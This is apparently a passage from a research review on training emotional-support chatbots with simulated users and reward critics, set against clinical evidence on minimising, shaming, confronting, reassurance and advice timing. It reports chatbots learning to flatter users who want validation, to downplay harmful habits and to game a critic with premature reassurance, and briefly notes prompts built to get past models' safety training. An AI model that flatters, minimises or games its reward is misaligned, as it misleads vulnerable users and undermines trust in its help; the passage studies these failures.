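A simulator that accepts any reassurance could teach a chatbot to minimise a user's worries, while one that rewards agreement could teach the opposite mistake. In the invented example of the woman whose sister has stopped calling, a minimising chatbot says that sisters fall out all the time, which plays down her fear of losing her sister. A chatbot trained to agree might say that her sister is being cruel and that she was right to make the accusation. That reply takes her fear seriously but could make the quarrel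 harder to repair.

Wrongly agreeing with a user and minimising their problem can look alike. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbots stopped mentioning the negative consequences of harmful habits, which plays down a real danger. But their gameable users already wanted to believe that the danger was small, so the chatbots were agreeing with them, whereas minimisation contradicts someone who says that the problem is large.

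Simulations provide good evidence of harmful validation. The chatbot gave approval to simulated users who wanted it, but mostly replied appropriately to those who wanted to be talked out of a harmful act. The simulated users' preferences therefore seem to have determined what it learned.

The corresponding claim about minimisation is inferred from the planner experiment and the evidence that simulated clients are easy to win over. None of the three studies of whole chatbots measured minimising replies. They also didn't train the same chatbot with both kinds of simulator, which would show whether changing what the user accepts is enough to change the mistake the chatbot makes.

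A chatbot trained with a single simulator might also learn both to take one person's side in a quarrel and to tell another that everything will be fine. Wang and colleagues' standard simulator includes users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and it may also respond well to general encouragement, so both habits could raise the chatbot's average emotion score.

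## Clinical research on minimising, shaming and confronting

Minimising replies seem to comfort real people less than they comfort the simulated help-seekers in planner training. In experiments, dismissing people's feelings usually brings them less relief than acknowledging them. The evidence on confrontation is more mixed, and the main experiments don't separate shaming from other kinds of dismissal. It is also unclear whether these replies make people hide their distress, which could make a harmful reply look successful to a critic.

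The table shows how each behaviour might sound in reply to the woman in the invented example, who accused her sister of never being there when their mother was ill and now can't reach her.

| Behaviour | What the supporter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising | Tells the person that the problem or feeling is smaller than they say | "Sisters fall out all the time. You're making too much of it." |
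| Shaming | Makes someone feel like a bad or inadequate person | "What kind of person says that to her own sister?" |
| Confronting | Disputes the person's account or presses them to admit something | "Stop blaming her. Admit that you started this." |

### Minimising

Much of the experimental evidence comes from studies that rate messages on a scale of person-centredness, which is how far a message acknowledges someone's distress and helps them understand it. The communication researcher Brant Burleson divided the scale into three levels with three steps each. At the lowest level, which includes minimising, the supporter denies or criticises the person's feelings. At the middle level, the supporter recognises the feelings indirectly. At the highest level, the supporter treats them as legitimate and explores them.

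In *Support seeker expectations, support message quality, and supportive interaction processes and outcomes*, researchers asked 234 American students to discuss one of their current problems with a program called ListenerBot. About three-quarters chose their studies or a relationship. The program asked five questions and gave a scripted reply to each answer. Some students got highly person-centred replies, while others got replies that denied and criticised their feelings. Students in the same group got identically worded replies, whatever they had written.

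The students rated nine emotions on seven-point scales before and after the conversation. Distress fell further with the person-centred replies. The reported statistics imply a difference of about half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.6 of a point. The students' opinions of ListenerBot differed about three times as much as their distress did, so a bad reply seems to affect what people think of a supporter more than it affects how they feel.

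In a meta-analysis of 23 studies, High and Dillard (2012) also found that more person-centred messages went with better outcomes, but the link was stronger when people judged how helpful a message was than when researchers measured its effect. In nearly all of these studies, participants only imagined a situation. In the two that had people discuss their own problems with a supporter working for the researchers, the correlation between person-centredness and feeling better was about 0.25, which is about the same size as the ListenerBot result. The benefit in real conversations is therefore probably moderate, and smaller than the studies of imagined situations suggest.

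These results suggest that rewarding a reduction in distress need not favour minimisation. If simulated help-seekers reacted as these students did, acknowledging their feelings would reduce distress more than minimising them, and would usually earn a larger reward. A planner that learns to minimise may do so because the simulated person reacts unlike a real one, or because the reward for a small improvement is too large.

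The second explanation is realistic, because people can feel somewhat better even after bad support. In *The Effects of Person-Centered Social Support Messages on Recipient Distress over Time* (Rains and High, 2021), 281 people talked to a computerised supporter and rated their distress before the conversation, after each of four messages and at the end. Distress fell significantly from beginning to end in both groups, including the one given messages low in person-centredness. Under PPDPP's main rule, a conversation succeeds once the critic's answers average out at "better", and some of these people could truthfully have said they felt better.

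Describing the problem may have brought some relief by itself, so this doesn't mean that the dismissive messages helped. Later dismissive messages made little difference to people's distress. A score taken only before and after a conversation would not separate the two effects.

All these ratings also come from a single session. *Explaining the Durable Effects of Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Communication* describes an experiment with 255 pairs of people and a follow-up three weeks later. The paper starts from the premise that person-centred messages have documented benefits, but that researchers don't yet know how they produce lasting effects.

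Dismissal may also make people feel worse than before. In a 2011 experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti, students did a stressful maths task and received either validating feedback, which treated their reactions as understandable, or invalidating feedback, which dismissed them. Negative feelings, heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) all rose in the students who received invalidating feedback. In those who received validating feedback, heart rate fell and negative feelings did not change significantly, but skin conductance still rose. *The power of invalidating communication* (Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, 2016) also links invalidating feedback to emotional, physiological and social signs of feeling threatened.

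Benitez, Howard and Cheavens tested responses to anger in three randomised experiments. According to Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive*, students wrote for five minutes about a time when they had been intensely angry, then described it aloud to a researcher. Some wrote about a theft or an unfaithful partner. A validating researcher might reply, "Of course you'd be angry about that." Mood and positive feelings dropped less in students who heard such replies than in those whose anger the researcher dismissed.

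An experiment that compares only validation with dismissal can't show whether one helps or the other harms. *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance When Communicating Support* reports two experiments that included a middle level, using messages to people whose parent had died. Moderately person-centred messages provoked less reactance (resistance to feeling pushed) than dismissive ones. People also rated the moderate messages as better support than the dismissive ones, and as effective as the highly person-centred ones. A supporter may therefore provide much of the benefit just by not dismissing the person, at least in the recipient's opinion.

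Bereaved people describe something similar outside the laboratory. Lehman, Ellard and Wortman (1986), in *Social Support for the Bereaved*, asked 94 of them which attempts at support had helped. They most often named contact with someone in a similar position and chances to express their feelings. The unhelpful attempts they named most often were advice and encouragement to recover. Such encouragement can easily minimise grief, as when someone tells a widow that she'll soon be her old self.

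The supporters who made unhelpful remarks may have known what would be better to say. When Lehman and colleagues asked 100 other people what they would say to someone bereaved, most of the answers were of the helpful kind. Perhaps anxiety leads people to say the wrong thing when they face someone in grief. The interviews can't show how much harm the unhelpful remarks did, since people may remember a tactless comment for years even if it didn't change how they coped.

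### Shaming

The lowest level of Burleson's scale includes criticism of a person's feelings, which comes close to shaming. ListenerBot's dismissive replies both criticised and denied feelings, so we can't tell from the experiment which did more damage. Criticising a feeling is also milder than attacking the person who has it. Telling the woman "You shouldn't be this upset" is unkind, but less so than telling her that she is a bad sister.

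The history of addiction treatment has harsher examples. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) retells a 1983 newspaper account of a company doctor trying to get an executive to stop drinking. Critical colleagues surrounded the man and threatened to fire him unless he got help quickly. When he tried to deny he had a problem, the doctor told him to shut up, adding, "Alcoholics are liars, so we don't want to hear what you have to say."

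That reply shames the executive and leaves him nothing useful to say, because the doctor has already decided that any denial is a lie. He could agree to keep his job while still believing he had no problem. Someone who judged the meeting only by whether he accepted treatment might call it a success. We can't tell from the anecdote whether the treatment worked, and one case couldn't establish whether the approach works in general.

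Shaming plausibly makes people disclose less, since people often hide what they are ashamed of. This would be especially harmful in emotional support, where people might hide drinking, debt or self-harm. But the ListenerBot experiments don't test this directly, and researchers could hardly justify shaming distressed people to find out. It would be more acceptable to interview people about what they have kept from a therapist and why.

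A supporter can discuss responsibility without shaming anyone. The woman may have said something cruel to her sister, and comfort that ignores this could leave the conflict unresolved. Psychologists often distinguish guilt about something a person did from shame about what kind of person they are. Guilt about the accusation might lead her to apologise, while shame could make her avoid her sister and talking about her.

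### Confronting

The best-known experiment on confrontation is small, and its results are too complicated to reduce to a simple warning against it. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned each person to a confrontational counsellor, a client-centred counsellor or a waiting list.

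The confrontational style provoked significantly more resistance, and clients who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. Yet the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. Across the study, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down at one year.

The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later, with a correlation of 0.65. If confrontation caused all of this correlation, it would explain about 42% of the variation in later drinking. But clients who didn't want to change may have both provoked more confrontation and drunk more later. Miller and colleagues also describe confrontation as the single therapist behaviour that predicted the outcome, and picking one result out of several tends to exaggerate it. Because the study included at most 42 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to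 0.8.

The lack of an overall difference in drinking is also weak evidence, because if the groups were equal in size, each had only 14 people, too few to detect a moderate difference. The randomised comparison therefore supports the claim that confrontation causes resistance, but leaves open whether it causes heavier drinking.

*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* describes a study of empathy whose results are consistent with the correlation. Nine counsellors gave behaviour therapy to problem drinkers while three supervisors watched and ranked how well each one showed an understanding of the client. The ranking predicted the clients' drinking six months later with a correlation of 0.82, which fell to 0.71 after a year and 0.51 after two. These correlations are unusually strong for any feature of a therapist. But with only nine counsellors, the more empathic ones could easily have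 been better in other ways, and a lack of empathy isn't the same as confrontation.

Research on everyday support suggests why confrontation provokes resistance. In *How the comforting process fails*, 325 married adults who had had a marital disagreement evaluated a hypothetical supportive message. Resistance (reactance) was associated with messages that seemed domineering or poorly argued. "Admit that you started this" has both faults if the supporter has heard only a few sentences about the argument.

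The drinking trial also complicates the criticism of simulated clients. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a confrontational counsellor got ordinary simulated smokers to commit to change almost as often as a general motivational one did. The trial with real drinkers didn't find a difference in overall results either, so the simulated result may be less unrealistic than it looks. The trial's clearest contrast was in how much clients resisted during sessions. A simulation could therefore get the final outcome roughly right while leaving out the resistance that would steer a planner away from confrontation.

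### Expressed and felt distress

Felt distress is what a person experiences, and expressed distress is the part that appears in the conversation. A critic has access only to expressed distress. If the woman hears that she is making too much of the quarrel, she might decide that explaining further is pointless and write, "You're probably right, thanks." Her expressed distress has dropped while her felt distress hasn't changed, and a critic could score this as relief.

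Each step is believable, but the evidence for the first, that dismissal makes people say less, is weak. In the experiment with 234 students, those who received dismissive replies wrote about as much as the others and used emotion words at a similar rate. In two earlier ListenerBot experiments, reported by Rains, Pavlich and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating the Scope and Theoretical Mechanisms of Person-Centered Social Support*, the quality of the replies didn't affect how people discussed their thoughts and feelings either. By contrast, Jones and Wirtz (2006) found that person-centred replies from a human supporter encouraged people to use more emotion words.

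The ListenerBot study may have made it unusually hard to withdraw. Students sat in a research lab and answered the same five questions whatever they thought of the replies, whereas someone at home can close the window. People may also find it easier to keep talking to something they know is a program. A dismissive friend might gossip or think less of you, but there is little risk of either with a program that displays green text on a black screen.

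The same experiment also suggests that users could withdraw in later conversations. Before the conversation, the researchers told some students that earlier users had nearly always found ListenerBot unhelpful, and others that it had nearly always helped. The first group wrote less, though the effect was small. Someone who has had a bad conversation with a chatbot might similarly expect little from the next one and reveal less in it. A planner trained on separate conversations would get no penalty for causing this.

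Some people respond to poor support by being more open. Dyregrov, in *Micro-sociological Analysis of Social Support Following Traumatic Bereavement*, interviewed 69 parents who had lost a child to suicide, an accident or sudden infant death. Most had met with some unhelpful responses or hadn't received support they expected, but the parents still considered being open about their situation their best strategy. The confronted drinkers also voiced their resistance, clearly enough for researchers to measure it from audiotapes.

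The ListenerBot results suggest that a critic could also misjudge distress when nobody has concealed anything. The two groups of students wrote similar amounts with similar proportions of emotion words, but their private ratings showed different changes in distress. A critic that relied on emotion words could miss that difference. A good language model might do better because it would use more than word counts, but PPDPP's one-sentence replies would give it less text to work with than the 129 words that each student wrote on average.

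Researchers could test this with Rains and High's design, in which people rated their distress after every message. A critic would estimate how each person felt from the same conversations, without seeing the ratings. If it overestimated relief more often after dismissive messages than after person-centred ones, that would be good evidence of a gap between expressed and felt distress. Comparing the length and detail of people's answers would show whether the gap arose because people disclosed less.

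### Helpful challenge and reappraisal

A supporter can help someone see a problem as smaller. Burleson and Goldsmith's theory of comforting gives a central role to reappraisal, which means coming to see a situation, or one's reaction to it, as more manageable. Rains and colleagues found support for this in both of their experiments. Person-centred replies made people feel that their emotions were valid, which led them to reappraise the situation, and this reduced their distress. They randomised the replies but not the later steps, so the order of those steps is partly an assumption.

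The supporter's reply and a minimising one can therefore lead to the same thought, that the quarrel may blow over. With reappraisal, the woman reaches that thought by considering what she knows about her sister. A minimising supporter just tells her so, usually before learning enough to judge. Normalising, or telling people that others would feel the same, can also sound like minimising, but "Of course you'd be angry" makes a feeling seem common without making it seem trivial.

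These invented pairs show how small the difference in wording can be.

| Helpful reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|
| Normalising: "A lot of people would be shaken by a row like that." | Minimising: "Everyone has rows like that. You'll get over it." |
| Reappraising: "You said she went quiet once before and then rang. Could this be similar?" | Minimising: "She'll ring. There's nothing to worry about." |
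| Discussing responsibility: "It sounds as if you regret what you said to her." | Shaming: "You should be ashamed of what you said to her." |
| Challenging: "You'd like to make up, but you don't want to ring first. How do you see that?" | Confronting: "You can't really want to make up, or you'd have rung by now." |

In the second pair, the helpful reply uses something the woman has said and asks whether it applies. She might answer that this time is different because their mother has since died, and the supporter would learn something important. The prediction in the harmful reply may turn out to be right, but the reply gives her no reason to believe it.

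Hill treats challenge as a helping skill that belongs to the insight stage of her model, after the client has had a chance to explore the problem. Huang and colleagues drew on her textbook but classified confrontation as an inappropriate strategy, without explaining how it differs from challenge. Their classification may still be reasonable, because they used prompts designed to get past the models' safety training. That suggests they wanted something harsher than a careful question about a contradiction.

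But it's still hard to tell exactly what the planner was choosing when it chose confrontation. The timing would matter too, since "How do you see that?" could be a fair question once the woman has explained the quarrel but could sound like an accusation if the supporter opened with it.

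## Clinical research on reassurance, advice and ending early

Reassurance often brings quick relief, but the worry can soon return, especially in people who repeatedly seek reassurance. Advice is usually more welcome after the supporter has acknowledged how the person feels and asked about the problem. Relief at the end of a conversation is an unreliable measure of help, because it may not last and is weak evidence of what the supporter did. But brief support can still be useful, and many people stop therapy because they have improved enough.

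### Reassurance that wears off

Reassurance fails most clearly in health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with health anxiety take ordinary bodily sensations as signs of serious illness, and in OCD, intrusive thoughts lead to rituals such as checking or washing. Suppose a man feels a twinge in his chest and asks his wife whether it could be his heart. She says it's nothing, and he calms down. The next day he feels another twinge and asks again.

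Salkovskis and Warwick (1986), in *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance*, suggested that asking such questions helps to keep the anxiety going. They saw it as avoidance, because the man escapes his fear for the moment but never learns that it would have passed without his wife's answer. They measured the short-term and long-term effects of medical reassurance in two patients, and the results fitted this explanation. A treatment that removed the reassurance, so that patients had to face the fear themselves, worked quickly. Two patients are too few to show how often reassurance has this effect.

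Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, studied 95 people whose breast or testicular cancer was in remission. They recorded two consecutive consultations with each patient, and 97% of the consultations included some reassurance. Patients' anxiety fell after the first consultation but had returned to its earlier level by the next one.

The immediate fall in anxiety was unrelated to the amount or kind of reassurance the doctor gave, so a patient's relief on leaving the room could not be used to judge how well the doctor had reassured them. Among the patients who were most anxious at the start, anxiety tended to rise by the next appointment if the doctor had offered a lot of unprompted reassurance, such as "you look well", and to fall if the doctor had offered little.

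Stark and colleagues found no sign that anxious patients had simply received more of this reassurance. But they tested several kinds of reassurance at several points in time, so some of the associations could be due to chance. Patients also filled in the first and last questionnaires just before an appointment, when someone who has had cancer may well be nervous. The return of their anxiety may partly reflect dread of the next check-up rather than reassurance wearing off.

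Guilt may also play a part in OCD. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, gave questionnaires to 53 people with OCD and 591 people recruited outside clinics, and found that those who sought reassurance more intensely tended to report more guilt. The guilt could cause the reassurance seeking, result from it, or both.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, note that refusing to reassure people with OCD can also provoke strong reactions in them and distress their families. They distinguish seeking reassurance, which aims at certainty that no harm will come, from seeking support, which aims at help in coping with distress. If a woman asks whether she has left the stove on, "It's definitely off" is reassurance. "I can see how hard this is. Shall we sit with it for a few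 minutes?" is support, because it acknowledges her distress without answering her question.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest helping people shift from seeking reassurance to seeking support, but this may be difficult. They interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, and those with health anxiety didn't report seeking support. When they wrote, hardly anyone had tested the approach as a treatment.

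Most people who want emotional support have neither condition, and ordinary reassurance often does no harm. Someone who worries that a friend is angry, and hears a good reason to doubt it, may stop worrying. The warning sign is that someone keeps returning with the same question. A planner trained on separate conversations can't learn to detect this pattern. If the man with the chest pain came back every night for a week and left calmer each time, the critic would score every conversation as a success.

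### Comfort and explanation

Whether reassurance lasts may also depend on its content. Pincus, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care*, reviewed 16 studies of consultations with doctors and other practitioners. They were mainly interested in patients with unexplained pain, such as back pain, though many of the studies included a mix of patients. They distinguished affective reassurance, which comforts patients, from cognitive reassurance, which gives them explanations.

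| | Affective reassurance | Cognitive reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the practitioner does | Shows warmth and empathy, or makes general remarks such as "I don't think you should worry" | Explains symptoms, rules out serious disease, agrees on goals and discusses what is likely to happen |
| Right after the consultation | Better outcomes in three studies, worse in two | Better outcomes in eight studies |
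| At follow-up | More symptoms or less improvement in three studies | Improved symptoms in seven studies and less use of health care in three |

The studies fairly consistently favoured explanation, although two found no link between cognitive reassurance and whether symptoms cleared up. Pincus and colleagues conclude that practitioners who are short of time should prioritise clear explanations.

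They also say that the studies can't establish cause and effect, because the researchers only observed what happened. Practitioners may have offered more comfort to patients who were already doing badly. Two of the three studies that linked comfort to worse outcomes adjusted for the patients' condition at the start, and the third found no relationship between the patients' initial pain and how the practitioner communicated. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

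For emotional support, the bigger difficulty is that the affective category includes both empathy and telling someone not to worry. A practitioner who recognises that a patient is frightened and one who brushes the fear aside could both score high for affective reassurance. The review is therefore weak evidence against empathy.

A chatbot also has less to explain than a doctor, who may have good grounds after examining a patient for saying that the pain isn't dangerous. Nobody in an emotional support conversation can know whether an employer will cut someone's job. The supporter can explain that worry often disturbs sleep, or how redundancy usually works, but has no basis for confidently predicting that things will turn out well.

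Experiments on advice suggest that it helps to comfort people first, at least when comfort means acknowledging their feelings. Coia and Morley argued that comfort gets in the way of explanation, because patients who already feel reassured are no longer motivated to think through what the doctor tells them. If this theory, which Pincus and colleagues set out to examine, held for emotional support, comforting people first would be a mistake.

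### When to give advice

The communication researcher Bo Feng proposed that supporters offer emotional support first, then ask about the problem, and give advice last. Emotional support helps calm the person and makes the conversation feel safer. Asking questions lets the supporter find out whether the person wants advice and avoid suggesting something irrelevant or already tried.

Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, tested this order with 572 students in the United States and 540 in China. Each student read a conversation and imagined having it with a friend, either after failing an exam or while wanting a raise in an underpaid part-time job. Each conversation had 11 versions, all with the same advice. The versions differed in whether the friend also offered emotional support or asked about the problem, and whether this came before or after the advice. The students rated the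 quality of the advice and how likely they were to follow it, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| What the friend did | Quality of advice | Intention to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support before advice | 5.74 | 5.31 |
| Emotional support after advice | 5.49 | 4.93 |
| No emotional support | 5.15 | 4.81 |
| Questions about the problem before advice | 5.76 | 5.28 |
| Questions about the problem after advice | 5.15 | 4.96 |
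| No questions about the problem | 5.21 | 4.82 |

Participants rated the same advice higher when it came later. Questions asked after the advice did not improve its ratings, which makes sense, since asking them then only shows that the friend gave advice without knowing enough. Emotional support that followed the advice still helped somewhat. The pattern was similar in both countries, although American students gave the advice higher ratings overall.

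Feng also compared the full sequence with one in which the friend asked questions before offering emotional support. The full sequence scored about half a point higher on both measures. The printed averages for the two measures may be swapped, though. As printed, advice given straight after emotional support, without questions first, scored higher for quality than the full sequence, which contradicts Feng's conclusion. The half-point advantage is about the same either way.

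These effects are small. The presence and timing of emotional support accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in quality ratings, and questions for about 4%. An earlier test by Feng, with European American participants, did not find that asking questions first improved advice. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for giving emotional support first than for asking questions first.

The experiment may also underestimate how much timing matters, because the advice was good, the problems were mild and the person in the conversation had said they didn't know what to do. An unwanted suggestion to someone who has just lost their job could be received much worse. On the other hand, the students were only imagining the conversation, and nobody measured whether the advice worked. Students can rate a suggestion highly without ever acting on it.

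In an experiment with 475 Chinese and American students, *Features and effects of advice in supportive interactions in two cultures* found that advice was more effective when the adviser was polite, explained why the suggestion would work and how to carry it out, and addressed its limitations. PPDPP's simulated therapist could hardly do all this in one short sentence.

Supporters also shouldn't avoid practical help altogether. *Advisor Interaction Goals and Verbal Messages* reports that both advisers and the people they advised rated the advisers' behaviour as more helpful when the advisers were more intent on solving the problem, but not when they were more intent on giving emotional support. This fits human judges' preference for DPDP, which tended to give advice, over the more empathetic PPDPP.

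Malloch, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Advice Padded With Encouragement*, proposed adding encouragement as a fourth and final step, after the advice. "I think you can do this" means more when the supporter knows what "this" is. At the start of a conversation, it would be premature reassurance.

### Peer supporters and experts

Even trained supporters can find it hard to hold back advice. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) asked 12 peer supporters in Singapore to chat with a client simulated by GPT-4o. Peer supporters offer non-clinical help and often draw on their own experience of mental health problems. Six mental health professionals then watched recordings of two conversations each.

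The peer supporters and the professionals saw the conversations differently. According to Sim and colleagues, the peer supporters avoided giving advice, and one described a "very subconscious effort" to make the client feel that they were in it together. But the professionals found premature advice common. Some peer supporters made suggestions before they understood the problem, and one tried to distract the client by talking about leaves turning yellow. When another client mentioned wanting to "escape from all these", the professionals thought the supporter should have explored what this meant before turning to solutions.

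The professionals didn't judge how rushed or thorough a conversation was by its length. They criticised a conversation of about 23 minutes for heading towards an ending too soon. In a longer one, they criticised more than ten minutes of small talk, which had delayed any discussion of the client's feelings. Counting turns would have been a poor way to detect either problem.

An emotion score did not reliably show when to stop. Two peer supporters used graphs of the client's emotional state, displayed in the chat window, to confirm that it was time to finish. The professional who reviewed one of those conversations thought it had moved too quickly and resembled coaching, with little exploration. This is only one professional's view of one conversation, but the supporter had used the score much as PPDPP's training program uses the critic's average.

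The professional who watched another supporter's conversation suspected that the client was agreeing to please, so the supporter may have mistaken agreement for progress. A critic could make the same mistake.

The professionals also objected to abrupt or vague endings. One peer supporter finished with "Peace be with you", which the reviewer thought too vague to leave the client feeling settled. They preferred supporters to summarise the main points, acknowledge the client's effort and say that further support was available.

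The simulated client may have encouraged some of these faults. Professionals described it as "too perfect" and implausibly easy to calm, and one pointed out that it had asked for help and accepted the first suggestion with little resistance. A supporter who gave such a client early advice would see it work, but might be more careful with someone who hesitated or argued.

Only one professional reviewed each conversation, so we don't know how often two professionals would have agreed. Sim and colleagues also don't treat the professionals' standards as the correct ones for peer support, where shared experience and informality matter. The study had no real clients whose later wellbeing could help settle the disagreement. It is good evidence that supporters can overlook faults that professionals notice, but weaker evidence that those faults would have harmed anyone.

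### When directing helps

Directing is sometimes appropriate. Hill includes direct guidance among the skills for the action stage. A helper might tell someone how to practise a difficult conversation or suggest a specific task for the week. In an emergency, a helper may have to tell someone to call an ambulance without exploring anything first.

Outside an emergency, the person should be free to decline the guidance. A supporter who says "Try writing down what you want to tell your manager, and change anything that doesn't sound like you" is giving an instruction but leaves the decisions to the person. Saying "You need to confront your manager tomorrow" doesn't leave the person those decisions, and it would be reckless if the supporter knew nothing about the manager.

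This makes the rise in directing in Huang and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret, because a count of how often planners chose directing doesn't show when they chose it. Some of it might have been reasonable guidance if it came late, after several questions, but it probably replaced exploration if planners opened with it.

### Relief now and recovery later

The strongest test of immediate relief as a measure of help would compare it with how people feel later. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, ran such an experiment, although a film caused the distress. They showed 89 people a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling who had secret instructions on how to respond.

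Some of these listeners were empathetic, while others stayed emotionally neutral. Independently of this, half of the listeners reframed the film by pointing out that the footage had led to tougher laws and the closure of the cattle markets, and that people are also capable of great kindness. The participants rated from 1 to 10 how upset the film had made them. Two days later, they watched it again and repeated the rating.

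| Listener's response | Upset after the conversation | Upset after watching again |
|---|---|---|
| With reframing | 6.17 | 5.70 |
| Without reframing | 7.10 | 7.08 |
| Empathetic | 7.01 | No significant difference |
| Neutral | 6.23 | No significant difference |

Reframing helped immediately, and the benefit was still there two days later. Empathy left people more upset at first, but this difference had disappeared by the second viewing. If the experiment had ended with the conversation, it would have correctly shown that reframing helped, but it would have made empathy look harmful when its effect on distress was only temporary. Relief at the end of a conversation can therefore be informative, but not reliably.

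People with an empathetic listener tended to rate the conversation as more beneficial, at 4.51 out of 7 compared with 3.96, although the difference was not significant by the usual standard. Reframing made no significant difference to these ratings, even though it was the only response that reduced how upset people were. Empathetic listening also made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely straight afterwards. A critic might therefore score empathy higher than reframing if it measured gratitude, but lower if it measured reductions in distress.

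The listeners who reframed the film were also told to say that the participants' feelings were normal and legitimate, as were the listeners who were otherwise neutral. The study therefore doesn't show that supporters should skip empathy and go straight to a brighter view. The reframing also relied on true facts about what the footage had achieved. Experiments on minimising suggest that saying "It wasn't that bad" instead would have gone badly.

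These results are compatible with the finding that acknowledging feelings works better than dismissing them, because Nils and Rimé compared empathy with neutral listening, not dismissal. Their participants were also reacting to other people's suffering. Reframing the end of a marriage is harder, and a friend who tries it in the first five minutes may only show that they haven't listened.

Nils and Rimé also describe a 2004 experiment by Lepore and colleagues with a similar film procedure. Viewers who talked to someone who challenged their perspective recovered better than viewers who didn't talk, but those who talked to someone who only validated it recovered no better, which fits the evidence on reappraisal.

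Some effective treatments make people feel worse before they feel better. In exposure therapy, a person deliberately faces something they fear, such as touching a door handle without washing afterwards. Their anxiety usually rises at first, but they can then learn that the feared harm doesn't happen, or that they can tolerate the anxiety. If the therapist offered reassurance as soon as the anxiety rose, the person would feel better sooner but might learn less. Salkovskis and Warwick removed reassurance from treatment for this reason.

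A critic that assessed someone in the middle of an exposure exercise would probably record the rise in distress as a failure. But rising distress isn't itself a sign of good support, since a cruel remark also causes it. In exposure therapy, the patient has agreed to the exercise and knows its purpose, and a trained therapist can adjust the difficulty. Exposure therapy therefore doesn't justify a chatbot upsetting people who haven't agreed to it.

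### The case for short support

None of this shows that longer conversations are better. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, five to ten minutes of talking had an effect that lasted two days. The problem drinkers who had a two-session check-up cut their drinking by more than half within six weeks.

Therapists have also designed interventions to fit into one session. Schleider and Weisz (2017), in *Little Treatments, Promising Effects?*, combined 50 randomised trials of such interventions for children and adolescents with psychological problems. On average, those who received one did better than the control groups by about a third of a standard deviation. This benefit is modest but useful for something so brief, especially for people who would otherwise get no help.

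A single-session intervention is still much longer than three short exchanges, and its designers plan how to use the time. The person might learn how avoidance maintains anxiety, apply this to their own life and finish by making a plan. The intervention is short because they chose a small goal, whereas PPDPP's conversations can end before the supporter has reached any goal.

People in ordinary therapy often stop early because they need only a few sessions, and they aren't getting worse care than people who need more. Barkham and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-Effect Relations and Responsive Regulation of Treatment Duration*, found that clients who had attended only a few sessions were at least as likely to have recovered as those who had attended more. They suggest that people tend to stay until they reach a "good enough level" and then leave.

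This is a fair argument against treating every short conversation as a failure. But the analysis covers only clients who completed questionnaires at both the beginning and the end of therapy, which leaves out many who quit because it wasn't helping, so early leavers may look more successful than they were. These clients also generally had a say in when to stop, unlike the simulated help-seekers in planner training.

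### When three turns are enough

A short conversation is a good outcome when the supporter has found out what the person wants and given them enough of it that they choose to stop. Sometimes the person only wants someone to listen. If they want to solve a problem, they should leave with a step they understand and can take. Any reassurance should be based on something the supporter knows. The supporter should also give the person a chance to raise another worry, and should respond to any sign of danger.

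Suppose a man writes that his rent will be a week late and that he has been dreading the call to his landlord all day. The supporter acknowledges the dread and asks what he fears most. He says eviction, although he has never paid late before and his wages will arrive on Friday. The supporter points out that he can offer the landlord a definite date, and asks how he would like to word it. He writes a sentence he is happy with. The supporter then asks whether anything else is worrying him. He says no, thanks the supporter and goes to make the call.

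This exchange took three turns, and there is little reason to want a fourth. The supporter gave advice after an acknowledgement and a question, using facts the man had supplied, and never promised that the landlord would agree. The man had a chance to continue and decided not to.

Now suppose the supporter had told him that landlords deal with this all the time, then that he was strong enough to handle it, and then that they would find a way through it together. He might have said he felt calmer and ready to call. If the critic gave both conversations the same average, the planner would get the same reward for each. But in the second, the man doesn't know what to say to his landlord. The supporter also hasn't learned why the rent is late, and would have said the same things if the man had lost his job.

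Even the better conversation might not be enough if the man had written about the same call every evening that week and still not made it. Another well-worded sentence would probably not help much, and the supporter would do better to ask what happens when he picks up the phone.

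## Changes to the reward, the simulator and the available strategies

Researchers have proposed changes to the reward, the simulated help-seeker and the choice of strategies. Their experiments mostly show higher scores, but none directly measured minimisation or premature reassurance. The most informative result is that LDPP, a planner trained without a simulated help-seeker, still made suggestions quickly and rarely asked for details. Removing the simulator may therefore not help much if the reward stays the same.

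### Scoring the reply instead of the relief

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) introduce CARE in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*. CARE scores the reply itself, whereas PPDPP's critic judges how the help-seeker feels after a reply. CARE also trains the language model that writes the replies, not a separate planner.

At each turn, one model reads the conversation so far and writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good reply at that moment. The criteria fall under three headings: cognitive empathy (understanding the situation), affective empathy (recognising and accepting feelings) and proactive empathy (helping the person to act). The model also gives each heading a weight. A second model then scores several possible replies against the same rubric. If $w_d$ is the weight of heading $d$ and $\bar{s}_d$ the reply's average score under it, the reward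 is:

$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d$$

In one printed case, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond. The rubric weights proactive empathy at 0.45, cognitive empathy at 0.30 and affective empathy at 0.25. The reply's average scores on these are 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5, which gives a reward of 3.25, or 0.65 on a scale up to 1. Swapping the weights for proactive and affective empathy would lower the reward only to 0.61, so the weights make little difference here.

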